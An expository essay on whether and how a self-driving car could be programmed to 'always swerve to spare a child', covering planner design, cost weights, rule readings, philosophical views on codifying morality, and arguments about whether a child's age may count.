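# Programming a self-driving car to always swerve to spare a child, and how far this can be done

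## The rule, the car and the case that tests them

"Always swerve to spare a child" is a moral principle that a driver might hold and that an engineer might try to program into a self-driving car, whose software does the steering and braking. This principle, here called the child rule, is easier to examine with one fixed test case. A child is in the road, and the car cannot stop in time. If it brakes in a straight line, it will very probably kill the child. It can swerve onto the pavement, but it will then almost certainly kill an adult. The car has no other option, and the people inside it are in little danger either way.

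The case is one of a family of thought experiments that began with the trolley problem. In its best-known version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander at a lever can send it onto a side track, where it will kill only one. The closest to it is the tunnel problem, invented by the philosopher Jason Millar. A car is approaching a tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child wanders into its path, and it must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its own driver. Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) used this problem to ask who should choose the victim. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Millar drew on medical ethics to suggest that people who buy such cars should choose the car's ethics themselves. That has some appeal when the buyer is the one who may die, but much less in the test case, where the adult on the pavement neither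 bought the car nor agreed to its ethics.

Work on such cases falls under machine ethics. Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to…*, defines this as the field of giving intelligent systems ethical principles so that the systems can decide for themselves what is right and wrong. He separates it from ethical design, where people consider human values as they build a system, and from the debate over whether anyone should build such systems.

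The most direct tool is a rule-based system, a program that stores its knowledge as if-then rules and carries out those whose conditions hold. "If a child is in the lane and the car cannot stop, then swerve" is one such rule. Narayanan objects that a car hard-wired to avoid pedestrians has no room for exceptions when it must hit either ten children crossing the road or one person on the pavement. In a later review, *Machine Ethics and Cognitive Robotics*, Narayanan (2023) gives a variant with a cyclist in the road and a mother and child on the pavement, and concludes that a hard-wired command is of no use there. The objection is fair against a command such as "never harm anyone", which the car would break on either path in the test case. It is weaker against the child rule, which selects the swerve, although that rule has the same problem when there are children on both paths.

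### From sensors to motion

According to Narayanan, every self-driving design so far has three basic stages: sensing and processing, decision-making, and reacting. Engineers often divide these stages further. Perception turns raw sensor data into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels such as "pedestrian". Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner compares possible paths and picks one, and the controller turns that path into commands for the steering, brakes and motor. The cycle repeats many times a second, so the car in the test case chooses again with every new set of readings until it has either missed the child or hit someone.

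Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes a current version of this chain in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One component combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data to detect the objects on which fast reactions depend. Another, a vision-language model that handles both images and text, is for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car, which a separate layer verifies. Waymo acknowledges in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control. So in the test case, the component best at reasoning about an odd scene would contribute little, and any moral rule would have to be in the fast part of the system.

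An engineer could put the child rule there as a filter, which removes every path that breaks a fixed condition, whatever its other merits. The planner then picks from the remaining paths. Waymo's verifying layer works roughly this way. It checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and the company calls it a "hard backstop". Waymo doesn't mention a rule about children among these checks. In the test case, a filter against hitting children would leave only the swerve, while a filter against hitting anybody would leave no path, so the engineers would need a fallback.

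The rule could instead enter as a term in the score. Many planners give each path a cost and take the cheapest. A simple cost for the test case is

cost = *w* × (probability that the child dies) + (expected number of adult deaths),

where *w* is the number of adult deaths that count as much as the death of one child. Suppose that braking straight ahead kills the child with probability 0.90 and that swerving kills the adult with probability 0.95. Braking then costs 0.90*w* and swerving costs 0.95, so the car swerves whenever *w* is above about 1.06. With a second adult beside the first, at the same risk, *w* has to exceed 2.11. Whatever finite weight the engineers choose, enough adults on the pavement will outweigh the child. (Some legal systems forbid weighing people by age at all.) Where the planner is a trained network, the weight can enter during training. Waymo trains its driving software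 in simulation with rewards and penalties, and a company could set a larger penalty for hitting a child.

The last option is a separate module that comments on or approves the planner's choice. Narayanan's own reasoner, which uses fuzzy logic to grade actions by degree, keeps ethical reasoning separate from sensor processing. His 2023 review describes the general aim as a machine that can depart on moral grounds from what its control system first calculated. Engineers can inspect or replace such a module without changing the rest of the system. But the module judges only the paths it receives, so if the planner never proposed swerving, disapproving of the braking path will not make the car swerve.

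Some companies are removing the separate components in which such a rule could be written. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's self-driving software, defends the design partly on moral grounds. In a post that the technical blog qwagrox quotes, he argues that human values are very hard to codify and easier to learn from data. No line of code in such a network corresponds to the child rule, so engineers would have to rely mainly on testing to find out whether the car follows it. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai, who like Elluswamy was defending his employer's product, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale on which it operates.

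### Principles and encodings

A categorical principle is a moral principle that holds without exception, whatever the other considerations. If the child rule is categorical, the car swerves onto the pavement in the test case, and it would do so even if five adults were walking there. A prima facie duty counts in every case it applies to, but another duty can outweigh it. If the child rule is a prima facie duty, someone must decide whether the duty to spare the child outweighs the duty not to kill a bystander in these circumstances before it is clear what the car should do.

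Those terms describe principles, and the matching distinction for programs is between full and partial encoding. A full encoding is a program that does what the rule requires in every situation the rule covers. A full encoding of the child rule therefore swerves in the test case, and still swerves if there are two or five adults instead of one. A partial encoding tends towards what the rule requires but departs from it in some of those situations. The scoring planner with *w* set to 2 is a partial encoding because it swerves when one adult is on the pavement but brakes straight ahead when there are two.

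The word "always" makes the rule categorical. A program that treats sparing children as a prima facie duty can encode at best part of that rule, however skilfully its engineers build it, because another duty will prevail in some situations. The test case alone cannot show the difference, since the full encoding and the partial one both swerve in it. A tester has to vary the case, by adding adults or lowering the danger to the child, to find where the two programs behave differently.

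### Why the question arises for cars

A human driver in the test case has perhaps a second and reacts. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon said in Libération (2017) that behaviour in an accident has so far come from reflexes and unpredictable impulses, and that with self-driving cars people are handing a machine a decision they never made deliberately themselves. This also raises a difficulty for Elluswamy's plan to learn values from human driving, because any recordings a company may have of drivers in situations like the test case would largely show reflexes.

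The philosopher Patrick Lin, quoted in *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018), says that programmers, by contrast, "do have the time to get it right" and so carry a heavier responsibility when a car does harm. Melissa Cefkin, an anthropologist who has worked with Nissan and Waymo, expects the public to agree. She says in Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *Carmakers are grappling with the dilemmas AI will face on the road* that people excuse an individual who tried their best but will be less forgiving with a company, and probably should be.

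Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that drivers settle trade-offs case by case, while a self-driving system has to encode them across all vehicles. After Waymo's robotaxis failed to stop for school buses, the company issued a software update and recalled 3,067 cars, but reports of violations continued, according to Wilson (2026) in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 of the company's vehicles, as Claims Journal reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo is the leading company in the field, yet it struggled to make its fleet obey the duty to stop for a school bus, which also protects children and is far plainer than the child rule.

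### Whether dilemma cases occur

In a dilemma case, every path open to the car carries a high risk of killing someone. Some people in the industry deny that cars will ever face one. David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). He says that a self-driving car could not, in theory, get into a situation where it cannot prevent the accident.

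A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 counts against the claim in that form. NHTSA (2026), the US regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. According to Waymo's account in *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (Axios, 2026), the child came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimated from its modelling that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. So a car can face a collision that it does not prevent, at least from the speed it has chosen. But braking was enough to keep the child's injuries minor, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the car faced a dilemma in which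 it had to choose between two people.

Heather Roff, then at the Brookings Institution, objects to the form of the trolley problem. She expects self-driving cars to use a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making decisions without certainty about the state of the world. The system assigns a probability to each state it might be in and follows a policy, a mapping from those probabilities to actions, that maximises expected reward over a whole sequence of steps. The bystander at the trolley lever, by contrast, makes one choice with known results. Roff adds that a learning system would need hundreds or thousands of simulated trolley cases before it responded reliably, and that somebody would first have to specify the right response. She is right about how the system works, but a sequence of sensible steps can still leave a car with only bad options. The child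 rule is one possible specification of how the car should respond then, whether or not it is a good one.

A more modest position is that dilemma cases are possible but rare, and have taken up too much attention. Suryana and colleagues take this view, and they asked 18 experts about an everyday case, whether a car should cross solid double yellow lines to overtake a slow cyclist when the opposite lane is empty. Shipman (2025) announced a North Carolina State University study by researchers who likewise describe everyday, low-stakes traffic decisions as underexplored. Evans (2025), in *A Brief History of Automated Vehicle Ethics*, showed a symposium a slide that said, in capital letters, "stop talking about the trolley problem". Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) also objects on moral grounds that the framing treats somebody's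 death as given when the aim should be a future in which no one dies.

Yet the conflict in the test case also arises in ordinary traffic, on a smaller scale. "Self-driving cars are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems," Elluswamy wrote in an October 2025 post, reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. His examples were mild, such as whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* gives a harsher example, in which a bicycle suddenly enters the car's lane and the only way around it is into oncoming traffic.

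When a car passes a row of parked vehicles outside a school, moving towards the centre line gives a child who steps out from between them a little more time, but leaves an oncoming cyclist a little less room. Slowing down helps both but delays the passengers. The difference in risk on a single trip is tiny, but Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million miles without a driver. A lane position that added one serious cycling crash per 100 million miles would have caused about two over that distance, and the engineers who set it would have decided that cyclists should bear that harm.

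Dilemma cases are rare, which is a good reason to spend more effort on how fast the car drives near schools than on the choice between a child and an adult. But engineers still have to address that choice, because a planner that returns a path in every situation will also return one in the test case. If nobody wrote a rule for that case, the weights that the engineers set for cyclists and parked cars will determine whom the car hits.

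## Stating the rule precisely enough to program

To program a car to "always swerve to spare a child", a programmer has to define "always", "swerve", "spare" and "child". In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2014) argued that such problems become complex very quickly once the consequences of each path are uncertain. He was answering the suggestion that a car could just "avoid the child at all costs". He also warned that computers follow rules literally. Under Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being, a car might not brake before a collision, because braking would give its passengers whiplash. Language models now handle loosely worded instructions far better than any software did in 2014, but they are still too slow to steer a car. The code that picks the path in the test case will therefore do exactly what its programmers wrote.

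### The four words

The rule "always swerve to spare a child" can mean that the car must swerve, or only that sparing a child always counts in a path's favour. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy calls the first kind of rule an absolute principle and the second a contributory principle. These correspond to categorical principles and prima facie duties. Only the absolute version determines by itself where the car goes.

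The word "swerve" specifies how the car should protect the child, but whether steering works better than braking depends on the speed and the road. Taken literally, the rule would also send the car off the road for a child 200 metres ahead, even though it could easily stop. A usable rule must therefore apply only when the car cannot stop in time.

The word "spare" doesn't specify how much protection is enough. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, argues that Asimov's law is useless until somebody defines harm and decides how likely a harm must be before it counts. Any action could hurt someone, so a robot without such a threshold could not perform even basic tasks. A car passing a school at 10 mph has a tiny chance of killing a pupil, so with the threshold at zero, the child rule would make it swerve away from every child on the pavement.

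The word "child" has no exact boundary. A program can use a legal age limit, or it can treat youth as a matter of degree, as Narayanan's fuzzy reasoner does. Everyone in the cases below is clearly either a child or an adult.

The rule may also not need the word "child". Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, require a rule of action to state the agent's reasons in their most general form. They imagine an ambulance driver who uses the siren, without any emergency, to reach an appointment with his boss. If he would also use it to collect his children from day care, his real reason is that he has to be on time, and the boss is not part of it. Similarly, an engineer would presumably want the car to swerve for an adult as well when the pavement is empty, so the real reason for swerving is that a person is in the path. Whether that person is a child makes a difference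 only when swerving puts somebody else in danger.

### Four readings and five cases

Here are four ways to write the rule. Each applies when a child is in the car's path and the car cannot stop in time.

- Literal reading: IF a child is in the path, THEN swerve.
- Least-risk reading: IF a child is in the path, THEN take the path least likely to kill a child.
- Other-child reading: IF a child is in the path, THEN swerve, UNLESS the swerve endangers another child, in which case brake in a straight line.
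- Bystander reading: IF a child is in the path, THEN swerve, UNLESS the swerve would probably kill someone not otherwise at risk, in which case brake in a straight line.

Even these need numbers before they give definite answers. As before, let braking straight ahead kill the child in the road with probability 0.90, and let swerving onto the pavement kill each person there with probability 0.95. In one case, the pavement is replaced by a wall, and a child is in the passenger seat. Let hitting the wall kill that passenger with probability 0.40, and let braking leave the passenger safe. "Endangers" means a risk of death above 0.10, and "probably" means a risk above 0.50.

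| What the car meets if it swerves | Literal | Least-risk | Other-child | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty pavement | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
| One adult on the pavement | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve | Brake |
| Another child on the pavement | Swerve | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| A wall, with a child passenger | Swerve | Swerve | Brake | Swerve |
| Ten adults on the pavement | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve | Brake |

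The four readings agree only when the pavement is empty, and in that case the word "child" makes no difference. No two readings agree in all five cases, so a programmer who picks one makes a moral decision that the original sentence left open.

Modest changes in the probabilities would change some of the answers. If hitting the wall had a 0.60 probability of killing the passenger instead of 0.40, the car would brake instead under the bystander reading. If the child on the pavement had a slightly better chance of surviving than the child in the road, the car would swerve instead under the least-risk reading. Under every reading, the answer is the same for ten adults as for one. Anyone who thinks the number of adults should matter needs a fifth version, such as the weighted score described earlier.

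The literal reading also fails when one child is in the road and another is on the pavement. Once the car is heading for the pavement, the second child is in its path, so when the planner next chooses, the rule requires a swerve back towards the first. Dancy argues that when two absolute principles conflict in a single case, one of them must be abandoned. Here a single absolute principle conflicts with itself, and the only remedy is to add a condition.

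The least-risk reading avoids this by specifying the end but not the means. It is closer to what philosophers call a standard, which explains why an action is right, than to a guide, which helps someone choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates the difference with investment advice. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success is but is hopeless for making decisions in real time, when "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful. The least-risk reading can guide a car only if the planner supplies good probabilities.

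A rule to take the path "least likely to kill a child" can send the car down the path where more children are expected to die. Suppose one path would kill a single child with probability 0.90, and another would expose three children to independent 0.50 risks of death. The chance that at least one of the three dies is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, so the rule selects the path towards the three. The expected number of deaths there is 1.5, against 0.9 on the other path. An engineer who wanted fewer children to die would have to write "lowest expected number of child deaths" instead.

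### Whether the exceptions can be listed

The bystander reading has one exception, which looks wrong in some cases. If the adult on the pavement is the child's father and is waving the car towards him, many people would think the car may swerve, so the exception needs its own exception for someone who consents. If the father is also holding a baby, the car seems to lose that permission. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the main reason for doubting moral principles is that exceptions are common and exceptions to exceptions are not unusual.

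In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell makes the classic case against a complete list. He attacks the view that good judgement is deduction, in which a universal principle and a fact about the situation together yield a conclusion. The child rule fits that view exactly: always swerve to spare a child, there is a child in the path, therefore swerve. The view works only if a person's moral outlook can be put into such principles, which McDowell finds quite implausible for any reasonably adult outlook. He argues that however carefully someone drafts a code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes the drafter as wrong. This need not mean that the drafter has changed his mind, because his view may never have fitted a formula.

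McDowell then asks why people expect a formula. He blames the assumption that acting consistently must mean following a rule that someone could state, and he uses an example of Wittgenstein's against it. A man learns to add 2 and continues the series correctly as far as 1000, then writes 1004, 1008 and so on. His earlier answers were all compatible with this divergence, so they never proved that an inner mechanism would keep him adding 2. McDowell thinks people rely instead on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing. If even arithmetic depends on that sense, lacking a formula does not make a moral judgement less rational. A good person who leaves a pleasant party to comfort a friend has seen the friend's trouble as the fact that matters, and no ranking of concerns drawn up in advance could settle every such choice.

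The worry about the man who writes 1004 concerns what it is for a person to understand a rule. Engineers can inspect the mechanism that makes a program add 2, and they can build one for a car that executes the literal reading every time its conditions hold. McDowell's argument therefore does not rule out fully encoding any version in the table, but it casts doubt on whether the people who wrote a version would still endorse it in every case. He seems to be right about that, since the example of the father on the pavement took only one sentence to invent and is already a counterexample to the most cautious of the four readings.

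Dancy goes further and defends particularism, which in its strongest defensible form holds that moral thought does not depend on principles at all. Its core is the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature which counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. For example, if something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

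Holism is a stronger objection to telling the car to "swerve" than to telling it to "spare" the child. A child in the path is usually a reason to steer towards the pavement, but if the child is already leaping that way, the car has a reason to stay straight. It is much harder to think of a case in which a path is worse because it spares a child. Dancy allows that some reasons may happen to be invariant, and sparing a child's life is a good candidate. This favours the least-risk reading of the rule over readings that name a manoeuvre.

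Dancy's critics also make a practical objection, that people need shared principles to cooperate. As quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles*, he answers that most people can be trusted to act rightly without principles, just as they can be trusted to act sensibly without principles of rationality. That is plausible for people, who have long experience of one another, but a pedestrian has no such experience of a new car's moral judgement. A published rule would at least let her know what to expect.

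### The argument about machines

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue against autonomous weapons on the grounds that moral judgement cannot be codified. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out their argument. They reason that programmers have to give a machine step-by-step instructions, so it could exercise moral judgement only if such judgement were codifiable. Since it is not, the machine cannot exercise it. They take no position on what moral judgement does require, but they mention consciousness, practical wisdom and the ability to bring principles and particular judgements into balance, and hold that a programmed robot can have none of these.

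Purves and his co-authors hoped to find an objection that would apply to weapons but not to technologies such as driverless cars, yet neither premise of their argument is specific to weapons. If the argument is sound, it also covers the car in the test case. But its conclusion matters less for the car. Purves and his co-authors concede that a machine might make fewer factual and practical mistakes than a soldier, and rely instead on the requirement in just war theory that combatants act for the right reasons. No comparable requirement applies to driving, and if a car reliably avoids children, few parents will mind that it lacks moral understanding.

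The blog's author instead disputes the first premise, arguing that machine learning lets a system infer its own principles from large sets of sample cases, so nobody has to write them down. This argument has become stronger since 2015, now that several companies train a single network to drive. A network trained to follow the child rule may match human verdicts in many cases, but there would be no written rule to check it against, and somebody would still have to choose the cases. Leben points out that human judgements carry biases, including a preference for people who are familiar or related to us, and a network trained on those judgements would learn the biases too.

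### Ross's duties

In 1930, W. D. Ross proposed general moral principles that allow exceptions. His short list of prima facie duties includes keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, gratitude, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself and not harming others. He did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do overall, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as apparently a generalist about prima facie duty and a particularist about overall duty.

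Treating a principle as a prima facie duty protects it from the kind of counterexample McDowell had in mind. The case of the father on the pavement refutes "never swerve into a bystander", but not "the death of a bystander always counts against a path". *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* makes the same point about theories like Ross's, which are not obviously vulnerable to the uncodifiability critique because their principles are not absolute. But this means Ross cannot say that a duty always settles what to do. None of his duties mentions children either, so any special priority for them has to come from how somebody weighs one duty against another in a particular case.

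Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson tried to program those judgements for healthcare. In one of their cases, which Hooker and Kim discuss, a patient declines a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to notify a supervisor. The Andersons score each option on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Notifying scores 0, 1 and −2, and not notifying scores 0, −1 and 2. A learning program then uses ethicists' verdicts on many such cases to infer a general principle about when to challenge a patient's decision.

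Hooker and Kim object that the weights cannot stay fixed. Suppose framing an innocent manager for fraud would benefit ten thousand shareholders by one point each. To protect her, her autonomy must be worth more than 10,000 points, but 2 points would be enough if there were only one shareholder. The weight in a scoring planner has the same problem. A weight of 1.06 is enough to make the car swerve towards one adult, but it would have to rise to about 10.6 for ten. Ross's theory gives an engineer a sensible list of what to measure, but it does not supply the weights, so the engineer still needs a way to choose between clashing duties.

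### Testing a rule in modal logic

Hooker and Kim want to do without intuitions about cases. They treat an action as an if-then plan, in which certain reasons justify a certain act, and they test whether those reasons are coherent. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, apply the method to driving and treat the designer of the software as the agent, *a*. A plan with reasons *C* and act *A* passes their first test, generalisation, if

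◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) ).

Here P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". The arrow ⇒ₓ means that agent *x* takes the reasons to justify the act. In words, the designer must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while her own reasons for it still held. Stealing a watch because one can get away with it fails this test, since shops would lock up their watches if everybody did it. The literal reading of the child rule passes, since a swerve would still spare the child if every car swerved for children.

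The second test, autonomy, rules out a plan if the designer has to believe it is inconsistent with another person's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. Kim and colleagues imagine a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car while another driver follows close behind. Braking hard passes the test because the driver behind might still avoid a crash, even if that is improbable. The car should therefore brake, since no one could rationally believe that failing to do so is consistent with the pedestrian's plans.

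The result is less clear in the test case, because Kim and colleagues don't say how small a chance of survival is too small. The adult on the pavement has a 0.05 chance of surviving if the car swerves, and the child has a 0.10 chance of surviving if it brakes. If these chances are high enough, both options pass, and the third test is to choose the permitted option with the greatest expected utility. If all lives count equally, the car should brake, because braking leads to 0.90 expected deaths and swerving to 0.95. If the chances are too small, both options fail and the method permits neither.

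The method is still useful for the child rule because it shows that, on those assumptions, the literal reading is wrong in the test case, and it gives a reason that an engineer can check. But a test can only reject a version of the rule that somebody has already written. Kim and colleagues do not claim that their three principles are exhaustive, and Hooker and Kim leave people to work out the most general form of each plan and what it is rational to believe about the facts. McDowell would say that those are the points where people need the judgement he has in mind.

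### Rules with "unless" clauses

A more modest approach is to write down the known exceptions and leave room for more. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) describes the SLEEC method, which Townsend and colleagues introduced for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules. A SLEEC rule has the form "when this happens, do that, unless …, in which case …". Each "unless" clause is called a defeater, and a defeater can have its own defeater. For example, a care robot must open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why. A second defeater makes the robot open them after all if the user is highly distressed.

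The word "unless" is imprecise. Earlier formal versions of SLEEC treated it as an inclusive "or", so that "swerve unless an adult is on the pavement" meant "the car swerves or an adult is on the pavement, or both", and a car that swerved into the adult still satisfied the rule. Assadi and Inverardi replace the word with an explicit chain of IF, THEN and ELSE.

The order of that chain matters. Their general template tests the first condition and carries out the first action at once, and it comes to the exceptions only if the first condition is false. This works for the curtains because they changed the first condition from "the user asks" to "the user is dressed". An engineer who kept the child rule's own conditions would get "if a child is in the path, swerve; else if a bystander would die, brake", and the second half would never run when a child was in the path. The exceptions have to sit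 inside the main condition:

    IF a child is in the path AND the car cannot stop:
        IF the swerve would probably kill anyone not otherwise at risk:
            IF everyone in that position has consented: swerve
            ELSE: brake in a straight line
        ELSE: swerve

This version lets the car swerve towards the father who waves it on. It also forbids the swerve if he has a baby in his arms, because the baby has not consented. The word "everyone" covers that case, so the rule needs no further exception. This gives some support to philosophers who defend principles. In *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, Väyrynen describes the common view that ordinary principles need some refining but are close to correct ones.

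*A defense of a particularist research program* (2009) reports another defence of principles, by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge. They argue that anyone who knows what is right in a case thereby has a suitable principle available, which they call a default principle. This defence is less help to a programmer, who needs the principle before the case arises, with every condition spelled out. A hedge such as "other things being equal" can't be programmed unless somebody has listed the other things.

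SLEEC does not prove that a list is complete. The philosopher Richard Holton has suggested that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. If so, engineers could write a correct clause for each new case and never finish. The words in the clauses also need definitions. Goodall made this point about traffic law, where a computer would need to know what counts as an "obstruction" or as "safe". "Consented" is at least as hard to define for a car with a second to act.

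The method provides a rule that gives an answer in every situation it covers and that engineers can inspect and amend. Other researchers have developed ways to check SLEEC rules for conflicts and redundancy. The amended rule is still categorical but applies to a narrower range of cases. A program that fully encodes the amended rule only partly encodes "always swerve to spare a child", because the car brakes towards the child whenever swerving would probably kill a bystander who has not consented.

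## Deciding whether a child's age may count

In the test case, the child rule needs a reason for preferring the child that does not apply equally to the adult on the pavement. The only difference the rule mentions is age. Whether age may count is a moral question, but in the European Union lawmakers have already answered it as a legal one.

Comparing a 5-year-old, a 17-year-old and a 40-year-old is a good way to test the arguments on each side. The law often defines a child as anyone under 18, which groups the 17-year-old with the 5-year-old, although in most other ways a 17-year-old is closer to the adult.

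### Reasons to favour the child

The simplest argument is based on the years each person stands to lose. If all three would otherwise live to 80, the 5-year-old loses 75 years, the youth 63 and the adult 40. An engineer who accepted this argument would set the weight *w* in the scoring planner to 75/40, or about 1.9, for the 5-year-old and to about 1.6 for the youth. Both weights are above 1.06, so the car would swerve towards one adult to spare the 5-year-old or the youth, but they are below 2.11, so it would brake in a straight line if there were two adults.

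Counting the years people have left also ranks adults against each other. A 40-year-old has four times as many years left as a 70-year-old, a bigger ratio than that between a 5-year-old and a 40-year-old. Anyone who defends the child rule by counting years should therefore be even more confident that the car should choose between adults by age, which the child rule doesn't have it do.

The philosopher John Harris described a different argument, the "fair innings" argument, in *The Value of Life* (1985). It holds that people who reach a certain age have had a fair share of life, while those who die earlier have been cheated of part of that share. If that age is 70, the child, the youth and the adult all fall short of it, so they have equal claims and the argument gives the child no priority. In 1997 the health economist Alan Williams proposed a graded version, in which a person's claim is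 stronger the less of a normal life he or she has had. This version ranks the 5-year-old first and the 40-year-old last.

Some people who take the idea of a complete life seriously would not put the youngest first. In 2009, Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a system for sharing out scarce organs and vaccines that gives the highest priority to people between roughly 15 and 40. They reason that an adolescent has already received years of education and parental care, which an early death would waste, while an infant has not. Applied to a self-driving car, their system would favor an adolescent over a 5-year-old.

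Another argument is that young children are not to blame for being in the road. Under German civil law, a child under 7 is not liable for damage, and a child aged 7 to 9 is not liable for an accident with a motor vehicle unless the child caused it on purpose. From 10 to 17, liability depends on whether the young person had enough insight to see that the act was wrong. So the 5-year-old bears no responsibility for running out, while the youth usually bears some. The child's innocence removes a possible reason for putting the child last, but it does not justify putting the adult on the pavement last, because the adult has done nothing wrong either.

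Finally, adults have special duties to protect children. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which covers everyone under 18, makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. Of these arguments, only this one follows the legal definition of a child, so it treats the youth exactly like the 5-year-old.

| Reason for priority | Child of 5 | Youth of 17 | Adult of 40 |
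|---|---|---|---|
| Years left, if all live to 80 | 75 | 63 | 40 |
| Fair innings of 70 years | Full claim | Full claim | Full claim |
| Fair innings by degree | Strongest claim | Strong claim | Weaker claim |
| Complete lives, as in the 2009 proposal | Reduced priority | High priority | High priority, at the upper edge |
| Responsibility for being in the road | None | Usually some | Full |
| Duty to protect minors | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |

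The duty to protect children is a strong reason to build fences around playgrounds and to drive slowly past them. It is less clear that this duty permits killing somebody else. A teacher must do a great deal to keep her pupils safe, but few people would think she may push a passer-by in front of a car to shield one of them.

### Reasons to ignore age

The main argument against priority by age is that every person's life has equal worth, whatever its length or likely future. On this view, *w* is exactly 1 for all three people, and the car takes the path with the lower risk of death, which in the test case means braking. If the risks were reversed, it would swerve, whether for the 5-year-old, the youth or another 40-year-old.

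Harris, who described the fair-innings argument, also gave one of the best replies to it. He argued that everyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the same thing, the rest of their life, and nobody knows how long that will be. The adult may have 50 years left and the child ten. Children do have more years left on average, so the reply works only if the loss to each person matters more than the total number of years lost.

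A related argument is that giving priority by age is discrimination. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination by age, as it does by sex and race. But everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, whereas people do not usually change race, an important difference that the philosopher Norman Daniels stressed in his 1980s work on health care for the old. A policy that favours children can therefore treat people equally over their whole lives, because each of them benefits from it once. This answers the objection well for people born after such cars become common, but poorly for today's 40-year-old, who had no such protection at 5 and would now bear the extra risk.

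The remaining objection is that the choice is made in advance. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop and can only choose whom to hit. He asked whether a court could punish the driver for steering to one side, and answered "certainly not". Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, warns against drawing conclusions for cars from this case. Kohler asked whether to punish one person after the event, while a lawmaker has to set a rule for everyone beforehand. A court can forgive a driver who swerved towards an adult in a panic without approving of what he did, but a company that writes *w* = 1.9 into its software approves of the swerve and ranks every adult below every child before anyone is in danger.

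Public authorities sometimes rank people by age. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many countries vaccinated the oldest first, but they did so because older people were in more danger, and younger people only had to wait longer for the vaccine. A car that swerves to spare a child may endanger an adult on the pavement who was otherwise safe.

The case for counting age is therefore stronger when both people are already in the car's path. Suppose a child and an adult stand side by side in the road, the car can miss only one of them, and the risk of death is the same either way. Sparing the child doesn't increase the expected number of deaths or bring a bystander into danger. Someone who rejects the child rule in the test case could still accept age as a tie-breaker here, although a strict believer in equal worth would prefer a random choice.

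### What the public prefers

The largest study of public opinion on these choices is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors to a website saw pictures of a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups varied in size and in traits such as age, sex, fitness and social status. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

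The probability of sparing younger characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones. Since the car had to hit one side, people spared the younger side about three times in four. But that result compares young with old, while the test case compares a child with an ordinary adult. For characters shown alone, the probability of sparing a girl was only 0.15 higher than that of sparing an adult man or woman. The characters included babies, boys, girls, adults and elderly people but no teenagers, so the experiment did not measure what people think about the 17-year-old.

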